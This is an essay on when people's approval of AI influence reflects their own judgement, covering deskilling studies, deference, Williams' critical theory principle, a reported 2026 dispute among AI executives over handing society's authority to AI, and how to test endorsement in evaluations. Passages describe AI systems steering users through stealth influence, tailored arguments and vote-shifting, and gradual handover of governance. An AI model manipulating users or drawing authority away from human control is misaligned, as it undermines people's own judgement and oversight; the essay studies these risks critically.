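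It is harder to say which consequences of refusing are bearable. Losing the benefit of a useful tool can't count as a penalty for refusing it, or nobody could freely accept anything good. Spending ten minutes on the phone seems bearable, but losing a third of one's shifts does not. Wall's *Autonomy and Options* argues that an adequate range of options requires more than people usually suppose, and that an environment that supports autonomy is partly conservative, which puts it in tension with the market's creative destruction. A hospital adds an option when it introduces an assistant alongside its paper rota, but if it then drops the paper rota, it removes an option that some nurses may have organised their lives around.

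The first condition matters because acceptance is evidence of approval only if the person could have refused. Suppose half the nurses like the assistant. If it is compulsory, all of them use it, so the chance that a nurse who uses it likes it is still 50%. Now suppose nurses can call a good phone line instead, and 90% of those who like the assistant use it, but only 30% of those who dislike it do. The chance that a user likes the assistant is then 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If the phone line is so bad that everyone who likes the assistant and 90% of those who dislike it use the assistant, the chance is only about 53%, even though the nurses formally have the same alternative.

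### Two recent statements of the conditions

In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) arrives at a similar list from economics. Economists often treat people's choices as evidence of what benefits them. Ruan argues that this becomes unreliable when an AI system can satisfy wants it helped to create, or can pursue a person's stated goal while gradually making it harder for her to revise that goal. In Ruan's view, it also matters whether people have meaningful options, understand the relevant consequences, can refuse or exit, can still revise their goals, and share in governing the systems that structure their choices.

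Ruan's list does not mention skill, though someone who can no longer judge advice can hardly understand the consequences of taking it. The list adds a share in governance. A seat on the committee that chooses the rota software would give the nurse some power over the hospital's rule, but she doesn't need one to have a sound opinion of the software. Governance therefore seems to matter more to whether the rule is legitimate than to whether her approval is her own.

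Ruan also holds that gains in one respect can't automatically make up for falling below a minimum in another. This seems right for the four conditions too, since an excellent cancellation policy doesn't help someone who doesn't know what she signed up for.

*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which a decision can stop being the user's own when a chatbot behaves like a caring companion. In stealth influence, the system pressures the user under the guise of care or expertise, for instance by presenting one option as the caring one, and the user doesn't notice. In substitution, the system takes over the user's part in deciding. She stops working out her own reasons, tolerating indecision, and consulting people who might disagree. Each step is small, and she may be entirely satisfied with the result.

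Stealth influence describes version B well, and procedural independence already tests for it. Substitution is different because the system need not favour any particular answer. An assistant could give the nurse balanced advice every day for a year and still leave her unable to decide anything without it. The third and fourth conditions would detect that dependence, which tests for bias would miss.

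Xu and colleagues conclude that surface consent is not evidence of autonomy, and that one has to check whether alternatives were available, whether the user's reasons were her own, and whether she could have disagreed. They ask systems to keep alternatives visible and to support users' reasoning instead of supplying conclusions. They also require systems never to treat agreement as authorisation. This is too strong if taken literally, since an assistant that offers the nurse a Tuesday shift has to take her "yes" as permission to book it. It makes more sense as a warning about the cases Xu and colleagues have in mind, where people are under pressure or have stopped deciding for themselves.

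### Does AI use erode skill?

AI use could itself undermine the third condition, and the best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Some hospitals use AI systems that mark possible polyps on the screen during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the study in detail.

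Since the study compares two periods, a change in the patients or the season could explain the difference. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections. The two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths also did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. According to *Brainrot* (2026), the colonoscopies that used the AI were chosen at random. Random selection would have stopped doctors from saving the AI for difficult patients, but it doesn't make the two periods comparable.

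A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
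| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the removal differed significantly from its rate before, but the trial does not rule out a sizeable effect. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12, so if they started at 28.3%, their later rate could plausibly be between about 23% and 31%. A fall to 23% would be almost as large as the Polish one. The trial also had no comparison group that never used AI. Inexperienced doctors would normally improve over two years, so a steady rate could hide a loss.

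The two studies also differ in that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the fourth condition is fairly safe, because people can recover their skill by stopping. The third is less safe, because people still using a system would be judging it while their own skill was reduced.

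Training with AI may even help. In a study of only six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), those who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally.

Randomised experiments outside medicine give clearer evidence of cause, but over minutes instead of months. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve fraction problems, gave some of them an AI assistant that had the answers, and then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, with 585 people, those given the AI solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the others. People who mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, and those who asked for hints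 solved 76%, but this comparison was not randomised because people chose how to use the AI. People are unlikely to forget fractions in a quarter of an hour, so the gap probably reflects missed practice or less willingness to try.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the third condition because participants had to judge claims. Over a month, 67 people sorted real news items from fake ones, discussed them with an AI, and then judged new items alone. The AI improved their accuracy by 21% on average while they were using it. But by the fourth week, their accuracy on new items straight after the discussions was 15.3% lower than at the start. Their accuracy before each session's discussions did not change significantly, so they may have become less careful after talking to the AI without losing any lasting ability. *Verification Learning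 Theory* (2026) notes that the study had no comparison group.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that whether reduced practice leads to lasting loss is still an open question. An evaluator can't settle it by asking users. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had received AI help with a board game rated their later unaided play as more successful than people who had received none rated theirs, but they did not reliably play better. Results achieved with AI can also mislead an evaluator. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, these results overstated how well people would do alone by an average of 0.22 correct answers a minute. The only good way to find out whether people can still judge advice unaided is to have them do it.

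### Which lost skills matter

Many lost skills make no difference to endorsement. A driver who relies on GPS and can't navigate by the stars can still read road signs, and she will notice if she arrives at the wrong airport. Losing a skill matters if the person needed it to notice bad advice or to manage without the adviser. The nurse can forget how to draw up a rota by hand and still see whether the assistant has given her a bad one, but she loses her grounds for objecting if she can no longer tell that a run of night shifts followed by an early start is unsafe.

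In colonoscopy, doctors use the same skill to find polyps and to check the AI's work. If the AI misses a polyp, the doctor has to spot it on the screen. Programming is similar. *Brainrot* describes Shen and Tamkin's trial of 52 novice programmers, in which those with AI help ended up weaker at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging. They would need all of these skills to check AI-written code, so this weakness is more serious than slower typing would be.

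Endorsement needs a skill that *Verification Learning Theory* calls "delayed unaided judgment", which is the ability to accept, reject or withhold judgement on new claims, as the evidence warrants, months later and without the assistant. In its example, someone claims that a sports drink helps people who don't exercise, but the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. The right response is to withhold judgement, and a person could recognise that even after forgetting a great deal of physiology.

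*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) raises the possibility that delegating technical work might strengthen judgement by leaving more time for it. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes evidence from aviation that pilots' manual skills largely last while their skills in diagnosis and decision-making fade. If that holds for other jobs, people may first lose the skills that matter most for endorsement.

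### Capable people can still be steered

Meeting all four conditions doesn't guarantee endorsement. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. They had the skill to judge the advice and were free to reject it, but they often went along with it. The experiment shows that people can have a skill without using it, but it can't show how often this happens in practice because it used far more wrong suggestions than a real system would make.

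The analysts who followed an agent's lean, which was chosen at random, were presumably capable people too. In version B, the nurse could have called the clinic on any day of the year. She had an alternative, understood what was at stake in her job, was competent to judge it, and could change her mind, but the soothing may still explain why she stayed.

It is clearer to keep the capability conditions separate from the test of procedural independence, because an evaluator can then report that she was free to refuse but that something subverted her reflection. One could argue that she did not understand what was at stake, because she didn't know how the developer had trained the assistant. But if understanding requires knowing about every influence on her, the capability conditions would include the test of procedural independence.

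### Endorsing what one cannot refuse

John Locke imagined a man who is carried, while asleep, into a room and locked in with someone he longs to talk to. The man wakes, is delighted with the company, and stays willingly, although he could not have left. If he likes his companion for good reasons, it is hard to see why the lock should make his liking any less his own.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes freedom from autonomy. By that distinction, the lock takes away the man's freedom to leave but not necessarily his autonomy. It might or might not have changed what he wants, as being unable to reach the grapes changed what the fox wanted.

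Alternatives are therefore not strictly necessary for endorsement. They are mainly useful as evidence, because we would know more about the man's preference if he stayed with the door open. The same goes for being able to change one's mind later. Understanding is necessary, because nobody can endorse guidance without some idea of what they are accepting. Skill falls somewhere in between. A patient who can't judge a diagnosis may still have good reasons to trust the doctor, but then she endorses her reliance on the doctor, not the diagnosis itself.

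### The charge of paternalism

Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, criticises theories that make good social conditions part of what autonomy is. If people with few options count as less autonomous, she argues, others may feel entitled to decide for them. Despite the title, she accepts that upbringing and relationships shape people's ability to think for themselves. She objects to saying that a person lacks autonomy merely because her society denies her certain opportunities. The philosopher Marina Oshana, for example, describes two women who come to endorse being submissive housewives through the same psychological process. The theories Khader criticises can count one of them as less autonomous because she lives in a society where she could not leave.

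Khader argues that such theories harm the people they are meant to help. The usual argument against coercing people for their own good is that it violates their autonomy. If oppressed people have less autonomy by definition, this argument protects them less than it protects others. The theories also make it easy to overlook what people lose when others impose new opportunities on them. Khader imagines Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour, who straightens her hair and takes care to seem agreeable because her profession rewards both. She has come to enjoy these practices. A reform that took them away might give women more options in the long run, and a theory that counts options as autonomy can then treat Lydia as more autonomous, however she feels about the change.

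Defenders have several replies. Natalie Stoljar says that her theory requires opportunities, and that offering someone the freedom to do otherwise doesn't mean forcing her to use it. Khader answers that some opportunities are easiest to secure by coercion. The opportunity to avoid rubella, for example, depends on widespread vaccination. Catriona Mackenzie separates self-governance, which concerns how a person thinks and decides, from self-determination, which includes her opportunities, so a person can lack one without lacking the other. Khader replies that Mackenzie still has to explain why self-governance should take priority when the two conflict, and that the most likely explanation is that self-governance was the core of autonomy all along. Oshana replies that bad social conditions, not concepts, diminish people. But we choose our concepts partly for what they lead us to do, and Khader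 seems right that this concept of autonomy could make domination look justified.

She allows, however, that opportunities can help people reflect, and calls that view highly plausible. The four conditions assume nothing stronger. They are for judging how much can be learned from someone's approval, not how autonomous that person is. If a condition fails, the hospital or the developer has something to fix, but nobody gains the right to overrule the person. Xu and colleagues have a similar reason for assessing situations instead of labelling groups of people as vulnerable. They argue that a label gives others license to override a person's own account of what she needs, and that it lasts after her situation has changed.

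Part of Khader's objection still applies. If an evaluator discounts approval from people with few alternatives, a villager whose only medical advice comes from a chatbot will have her praise count for less than that of a city dweller with three doctors nearby, even though she may value the chatbot more than anyone, and with good reason. That looks much like the extra suspicion of oppressed people's testimony that Khader warns about.

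The best answer is to discount only some of the evidence. The villager's report that the chatbot correctly told her to treat her son's fever is evidence about the chatbot, and her lack of a doctor is no reason to doubt it. Her continued use of the chatbot is poor evidence that she prefers it to a doctor, so the health ministry shouldn't cite that use as a reason not to build a clinic. Her complaints should count in full, perhaps more than other people's, since she risks more by annoying the only provider she has. The same rule should apply to privileged people. If a bank makes its executives use an assistant, their continued use of it is no better evidence than hers.

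### When the assistant is the only way to get shifts

In version C, the first condition clearly fails. The nurse can refuse the assistant only by going without shifts and training, which few people could afford to do for long. The other three conditions depend on details an evaluator would have to find out.

| Condition | What to find out in version C | What the hospital could do |
|---|---|---|
| Usable alternatives | What a nurse loses by not using the assistant | Let staff book by phone, with the same choice of shifts |
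| Understanding | Whether she knows how it allocates shifts and training | Publish the rules and explain them to her |
| Unaided skill | Whether she can spot an unsafe or unfair rota | Have staff check some rotas without it |
| Changing her mind | Whether anyone can still run the ward's rota another way | Keep the phone line open and staffed |

A phone line helps only if nurses can use it, and Sen's conversion factors suggest what to check. It has to be open when night staff are awake and work for someone who is hard of hearing. Nurses also won't use it if the ward manager treats callers as troublemakers. If callers get only the shifts that nobody else wanted, most nurses will stay with the assistant whatever they think of it, and the hospital would be wrong to take their continued use as approval.

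Whether she can change her mind also depends on other people. One nurse can't go back to swapping shifts with colleagues if all of them have stopped. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models a related problem in simulated populations of 5,000, where the skill of people who don't use AI affects whether everyone ends up using it. The hospital might therefore keep a few wards on the old system, even if most nurses prefer the new one.

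None of this shows that the nurse's liking for the assistant is adapted. She may like it because it gives her the weekends she asks for. She may never have an alternative to the whole assistant if her hospital is too small to run two booking systems, but she could still be able to refuse particular things it does. She might turn down a shift without losing the next one, or ask a person to review a decision about her training. If she often does so and the hospital doesn't penalise her, her acceptance of the other shifts becomes better evidence of what she thinks.

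## Deference and public acceptance of AI authority

A person can be free to refuse an assistant's advice and well able to check it, yet prefer to do neither. Suppose the nurse's hospital opens a good phone line and she ignores it. She lets the assistant choose her shifts and courses, and eventually whether she should stay on the ward. She no longer looks at its reasons, and she says she likes it that way. This is deference, which means accepting another's judgement without assessing the reasons for it. Since endorsement is approval based on a person's own judgement, it isn't obvious that anyone can endorse an arrangement under which she stops judging.

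A person can judge that an AI should decide for her, much as a patient can have good reasons to trust a doctor whose diagnosis she can't assess. That reasoning works for a single diagnosis, but philosophers have mostly argued about a case in which the person defers on nearly everything.

### The deferential wife

In 1973 the philosopher Thomas Hill described a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and willingly moves to a new city for his job. In the passage that *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* quotes, Hill adds that she doesn't defer to him in exchange for his deference on other matters. She tends not to form her own interests and ideals, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his.

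Hill argued that the deferential wife is servile because she doesn't appreciate that she has the same moral standing as her husband. Whether she also lacks autonomy is disputed. On Harry Frankfurt's view, she seems to be autonomous because she identifies with her role without ambivalence. On Marilyn Friedman's view, she can also be autonomous if she has reflected and her deference expresses what she really cares about. Friedman applies this even to a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of her religious beliefs about marriage. The woman may see that staying will give her less control over her life, but value her faith more than that control. Friedman counts her choice as autonomous, though less so than the choice of someone who rejects such norms altogether.

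Other philosophers disagree with this view of the deferential wife. Susan Babbitt holds that habitual servility has become the wife's sense of self, so she lacks the kind of self that could be autonomous. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, quotes Michael Garnett's remark that deferential wives lead lives "not so much self-authored as ghost-written". This is close to literally true of someone who sends whatever messages an AI drafts for her. Marina Oshana goes further and denies that anyone who gives up making their own choices is fully autonomous, even if they could still make them.

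Oshana's view seems too strict for judging approval of an AI system. A man who lets his sister manage his money because he knows he gambles has given up some important choices, yet his approval of the arrangement looks like excellent judgement. But the critics are right that Hill's wife would pass a reflection test too easily, because she has hardly any values except her husband's by which to judge how she came to defer.

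### Answering for one's deference

Andrea Westlund's test of how people respond to challenges can distinguish the gambler from Hill's wife without ruling out all deference. It requires a person to be disposed to hold herself answerable to outside criticism. As Walsh explains it, she needn't win the argument, survey every alternative or value autonomy, and the argument may take place entirely in her head. She does have to see her deference as a choice.

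A colleague might ask the nurse why she trusted the assistant's judgment that a course in intensive care wasn't right for her and let it turn the course down. If she mentions the two courses it picked last year and what happened to a friend who ignored similar advice, she is giving reasons for her deference, even though she still can't say what was wrong with the course. Repeating that the assistant said so would not explain why she trusts it.

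An AI adviser creates a problem that a husband mostly doesn't, because the nurse could ask the assistant why she should trust it and read out the reply. That reply would probably be better than anything she could say herself. So her colleague should question her when she can't consult the assistant, and should ask something it hasn't prepared her to answer.

Westlund's condition also favours articulate people. A shy nurse with good reasons may go silent when challenged, while a confident one may argue well for a habit she has never examined. Counting internal dialogue is fairer to the shy nurse, but nobody else can observe whether it happens. The condition works better as an account of what deference requires to be a person's own than as a quick test of whether it is.

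### Deference over time

Walsh proposes assessing autonomy over time instead of looking for one decisive moment. She keeps Westlund's condition, adds ordinary competence in making decisions, and asks how far a person met both when she made a choice and while she kept to it, and how far she will be able to meet them later. Her example is a student who chooses nursing. At enrolment the student has weighed other subjects, and she often listens to advice but sometimes rejects it, so the choice looks like her own. Earlier influences had all pointed her towards nursing: praise for helping with a sick sibling, her guidance counsellor, and a health service in which most of the nurses she met were women. Walsh treats autonomy as a matter of degree and doesn't conclude from these influences that the choice wasn't autonomous. The student may also drift into nursing and only later make it her own.

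The approach handles mixed cases well. Walsh describes a woman who treasures her arranged marriage but won't have one arranged for her daughter. The approach doesn't require choosing whether her real view is her acceptance of what the marriage became or her rejection of how it began.

Walsh allows a person to choose even submission, as long as she was competent and reflective when she began deferring "and / or" while she continued. If meeting that condition at the start were enough, one careful decision in January would cover anything the nurse accepted from the assistant for the rest of her life, including advice she had become unable to question. It seems better to give more weight to whether she is competent and reflective now. Odysseus's case is different because he had himself tied to the mast only until the ship had passed the Sirens, and he had his judgement back afterwards. If the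 nurse could have answered her colleague in January and can't in December, deferring has weakened the capacity for reflection that made the deference her own choice.

### When an authority is worth following

Whether deference is the nurse's own is a separate question from whether it is wise. Joseph Raz, whose conditions of autonomy concern a person's abilities, options and independence, also gave the best-known account of when following an authority is justified. In his view, someone has authority over a person if that person would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by accepting the authority's directives than by trying to work out those reasons herself. Getting the matter right must also be more important than deciding for oneself.

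Raz also thought that an authority's directive should replace a person's own weighing of the reasons behind it, and not merely count as one more reason. Some arithmetic makes this less strange than it sounds. Suppose an adviser is right 90% of the time about questions with two possible answers, the nurse is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34

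or 34% of cases, and the adviser will be right in 0.27/0.34, or about 79%, of those. If she overrules it whenever she disagrees, she will be right 70% of the time, exactly as if she had never asked. If she always follows it, she will be right 90% of the time.

She can do better still by catching clear mistakes, which Raz distinguished from big ones. A sum of thirty numbers may be off by thousands without anyone noticing, but if exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong. Likewise, a nurse who defers about rotas can reject one that puts her on two wards at once.

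The arithmetic assumes that she knows how often the adviser is right. She can't judge that by how much she likes it, since users rate some risky guidance above average. Approval also plays little part in Raz's account of authority. A good adviser may have authority over someone who resents it, and people may knowingly endorse deferring to a bad adviser.

### A diagnosis, a moral choice and a vote

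Medical advice is the easiest case for deference. If an AI system reads scans more accurately than the patient's doctors, and someone has checked this against what surgeons later found, the patient does better by accepting its reading. Few people would value making their own diagnosis over getting a correct one. But whether to have an operation also depends on what the patient values. The system may calculate her chances to the nearest percentage point, but she has to decide whether three more years are worth six months of nausea and missing her daughter's wedding. Even if the system could predict her choice very well, she might reasonably want to make it herself, and on Raz's account that is enough to limit the system's authority.

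Suppose next that the nurse suspects a friend on the ward of stealing painkillers and asks the assistant whether to report the friend. Nobody can check a moral adviser's record the way they can check a record of reading scans, because deciding which past verdicts were right also takes moral judgement. The nurse also has reason to reach the answer herself, because her friend will ask why she did it, and "the assistant told me to" is a poor answer to give someone whose career may be over. Still, moral deference can be sensible. If the nurse knows she is angry with her friend about something else, she may do well to let a fairer judge decide whether the evidence is good enough, and then take responsibility for acting on that decision.

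Deciding for oneself seems to matter a great deal in voting, since elections are meant to give people a say in how they are governed. Voting also shows that deferring to AI can improve each person's judgment while making the group's decision worse. Suppose 1,001 voters are choosing between two policies, one better than the other. If each has a 55% chance of picking the better policy, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. (This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem.) If they all defer to one AI system that is right 90% of the time, each voter becomes much more reliable, but because they all vote the same way, the majority is also right only 90% of the time.

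Real voters read the same newspapers and share many mistakes, so the true loss would be smaller. They have long taken advice from parties, unions and churches, but those advisers disagree with one another, while a single widely used assistant would give its users similar advice.

### Conclusions and reasons

People seem to distinguish between asking for advice and handing over a decision. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 people in the United States and Britain fill in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. For someone who put family first, one adviser recommended keeping the time because being present is how you care for children. Another recommended the same thing because it left her free for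 a bigger job later. The third recommended the promotion because the money would help her look after her children.

When people chose an adviser to consult, they most often picked the one that shared their reasons but reached the opposite conclusion. It got 40% of the choices, about ten points more than the adviser that shared only their conclusion and eight more than the one that shared both. For new tasks, their preferences shifted towards the adviser that shared both, though none was consistently the favourite. People were also warier of giving an adviser a larger role, rejecting all three in 38% of choices about letting one act for them, compared with 12% of choices about whom to consult.

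The study's design doesn't quite support reading the 40% as a preference for being challenged in one's own terms, so the figure offers limited reassurance about flattery. Park and colleagues determined the "opposite" conclusion from the questionnaire rather than from what people wanted to do. A mother who values family above all may already have wanted to take the promotion, in which case the third adviser supported her wish by telling her that taking it was an act of love. The dilemmas were also hypothetical, and the researchers chose them because the values in each were clearly opposed.

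For every dilemma, the researchers produced a case for either option from either value, and readers could tell which option and which value each reply relied on. An AI system that knows what a person cares about can therefore defend nearly any conclusion in terms she accepts. She could then sincerely answer for the conclusion in her own words and appear to meet Westlund's condition. To find out whether the shared value affected the recommendation, someone would have to ask whether the system would have used the same value to recommend the opposite.

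### When a power produces its own acceptance

Governments and companies appeal to public acceptance. The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a limit on such appeals in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) and in essays published after his death. His critical theory principle holds that people's acceptance of a justification for a coercive power doesn't count if that power produced the acceptance. If a ruling caste controls the schools and temples, and the lower castes believe what they are taught there about the natural order, the rulers can't cite that belief as proof that the order is fair.

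One way to set out the reasoning behind it is this:

1. A power over people owes them a justification, and their acceptance of it normally counts in its favour.
2. Acceptance counts only if it is some sign that the justification is good.
3. If a power produced the acceptance of its own justification, people would have accepted it whether or not it was good.
4. So acceptance that a power produced doesn't count in its favour.

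The conclusion leaves open whether the power is justified on other grounds. A government whose own advertising persuaded people to accept a vaccine can still point to the lives the vaccine saved.

Premise 3 is the weak point. Democratic states run schools, usually with compulsory attendance, that teach children to respect elections, courts and the law, and most pupils grow up accepting the state that taught them. If the premise were true without exception, no stable democracy could appeal to the consent of its citizens. Williams saw that "produced" was the difficult word, and suggested asking whether people would give up a belief once they understood how they had come to hold it. This is a form of the reflection test and has the same trouble with people whose standards come from the power they are judging.

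A better fix is to ask whether the method used to win acceptance would have worked just as well for a bad justification. A teacher might tell a class that the courts are fair, take them to watch a trial, and have them read about a famous wrongful conviction. These lessons produce acceptance, but they would tend to produce less of it if the courts were corrupt. Having pupils chant that the courts are fair would produce the same acceptance whether or not it was true. Democracies also fund much of their own criticism. Britain has paid the leader of the opposition a public salary since 1937, and judges paid by the state regularly rule against it.

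So premise 3 holds for the chanting and fails, at least partly, for the lessons. The principle is therefore a matter of degree, and it still applies in part to democracies, which should not count loyalty as consent where it comes from flags and flattering history. We don't need to settle whether a whole system of government is justified to notice that its citizens would never hear about a particular failure. This is a reply to anyone who objects that we must already know what a bad justification is before we can apply the repaired version.

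Williams wrote about coercive power, which complicates applying the principle to AI. An assistant that people can switch off coerces nobody, but a system with the final say over benefits or prison sentences would. Coercion matters in the argument mainly because it explains why a power owes people a justification. It is also unclear when two AI systems count as the same power. A chatbot that persuades voters and a system that receives authority five years later may share no software, but if one company makes and profits from both, it would be odd to treat the voters' acceptance as independent of that company.

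### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI companies began to argue publicly about these questions. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems, which would be far more capable than people. The reasoning she describes resembles the part of Raz's account that concerns results. On this reasoning, if self-driving cars are demonstrably safer, people should drive less, and if an AI can prevent disasters better than anyone else, refusing to let it is irrational or even wrong.

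Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei had said that people would want AI to take over decisions where lives and safety are at stake, and that in many other cases they would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

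Rival executives had been calling for human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" and said people had to remain in control as systems became more capable.

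Amodei answered the same day that he did not believe in surrendering human free will to AI and that it was "absurd" to suggest he did. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that he too called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". He compared it to autocracy, which he said would not be justified even if it made decisions more efficiently. He had a "mixed" view of letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thought this was clearly desirable in many cases but might need limits where it costs many jobs or lets AI build its own successors too autonomously. In a passage quoted by Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

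Observers disagree about how much the denial settles. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said publicly, but thinks no lab has a workable alternative to handover other than not building superintelligence. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks support for handover can reasonably be inferred from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

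The three executives hardly differ in what they have said about government. In Raz's terms, Amodei holds that when it comes to how a society governs itself, deciding for oneself matters more than getting the best result, and Altman and Wang appear to agree. The line between a task and government remains unclear. An AI system that assigns intensive-care beds is completing a life-critical task, but it is also ranking sick people's claims against each other, which is the sort of thing that voters and ministers argue about. A society could hand over government to AI without ever deciding to, by delegating many such tasks, each for good reasons.

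*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI arrange the world once we "determine to our own satisfaction" that it is fully aligned, meaning that its aims are good. Teslo doubts that we could ever determine this, and asks what role most people's consent would play. By the time such a system exists, other AI systems may supply much of the evidence about it and many of the arguments for trusting it, in which case they would be partly responsible for convincing us.

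Some people accept AI authority without approving of it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says there is a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will take over the direction of society. The Harvard Crimson reports in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) that, in a lecture, he put this view down to a belief that the outcome is inevitable, not to a belief that it is good. Similarly, an AI developer told Teslo that he did not prefer a handover to AI but could see no other option. His preferences have not yet adapted to what he expects. If he later comes to like the idea of AI rule, his belief that nobody could have stopped it is a reason to give his new approval less weight.

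### What a vote would show

Amodei wants AI to answer to "legitimate democratic processes". The journalist Garrison Lovely objects in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) that no one voted to build machines to replace people, and that no one would. Suppose a country held a referendum on giving an AI system authority over its health service, 53% voted yes, and most voters had talked it over with assistants that leaned towards yes.

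Suppose also that experiments had found that the assistants' lean shifted the vote by eight percentage points across the electorate. If the assistants had leaned towards no, yes would have lost with 45%. The result therefore shows which way the assistants leaned, but very little about the merits of the proposal. A yes vote of 70% would have fallen to 62% and still have won. Even that assumes the experiments measured all of the assistants' influence, and a few weeks of measured conversations would miss how ten years of daily use had changed people's idea of a good decision.

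Over those ten years, the voters may have learned from how they recovered that the assistants were mostly right about their illnesses. A yes vote would then draw on experience that a bad system could not easily have given them. It would also matter a good deal whether the assistants had presented the case for voting no, and whether people heard about the system's mistakes from hospitals and reporters who didn't depend on it.

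AI can also influence a vote against AI authority. Developers who train their models to support human oversight may be producing models that are biased against AI authority. If those models influenced voters to reject it, the result would be weak evidence that people had independently chosen human government, and the governments and companies that kept their power should not overstate what it shows.

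Whether voters can reverse their decision matters more than the margin by which they made it. Walsh's question about the future also applies to electorates, including voters who haven't been born. Suppose voters let the system run the health service for five years, while enough doctors and managers keep doing the work to be able to take it back. The next electorate can then judge the results. If those people have left and nobody remembers how to allocate a bed, a second vote to keep the system would resemble the nurse's continued use of the only assistant that could give her shifts.

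## How to test for endorsement in an alignment evaluation

Long before anyone votes on giving an AI system authority over a health service, its developer could test whether users' approval of its influence is their own. Most alignment evaluations examine only the model, by sending it prompts and scoring the replies. This can reveal that the model flatters people or leaves out a clinic's vacancies. But whether someone endorses an influence also depends on the person, so an evaluation of endorsement has to involve people.

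*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) adds that automated tests can find persuasive arguments in a model's replies, but that an argument's effect depends on the reader, their existing views and the context. Gausen's team at the UK government's AI Security Institute therefore prefers randomised trials. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) also proposes studying people as they interact with AI in particular contexts.

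Eight measurements cover the three tests.

| Test | Measurement | What it measures | Main cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural independence | Random lean | How far choices depend on which option the AI favours | The AI argues for options that may not suit the user | Good arguments and manipulation can have equally large effects |
| Procedural independence | No-AI group | What people choose by themselves | Some people go without help | They may ask another AI |
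| Counterfactual reflection | Disclosure | Whether people keep their choice and their approval once they know how the AI influenced them | Someone independent has to write an accurate account | People may reject sound advice because an AI gave it |
| Counterfactual reflection | Opposing case | Whether the choice survives the best arguments against it | The case has to be as good as the AI's | People may follow whoever spoke last |
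| Counterfactual reflection | Delay | Whether the effect lasts | Weeks of waiting, during which people drop out | Habit can look like conviction |
| Capability conditions | Unaided task | Whether people can judge the advice without the AI | The evaluator needs tasks with known answers | People can have a skill and not use it |
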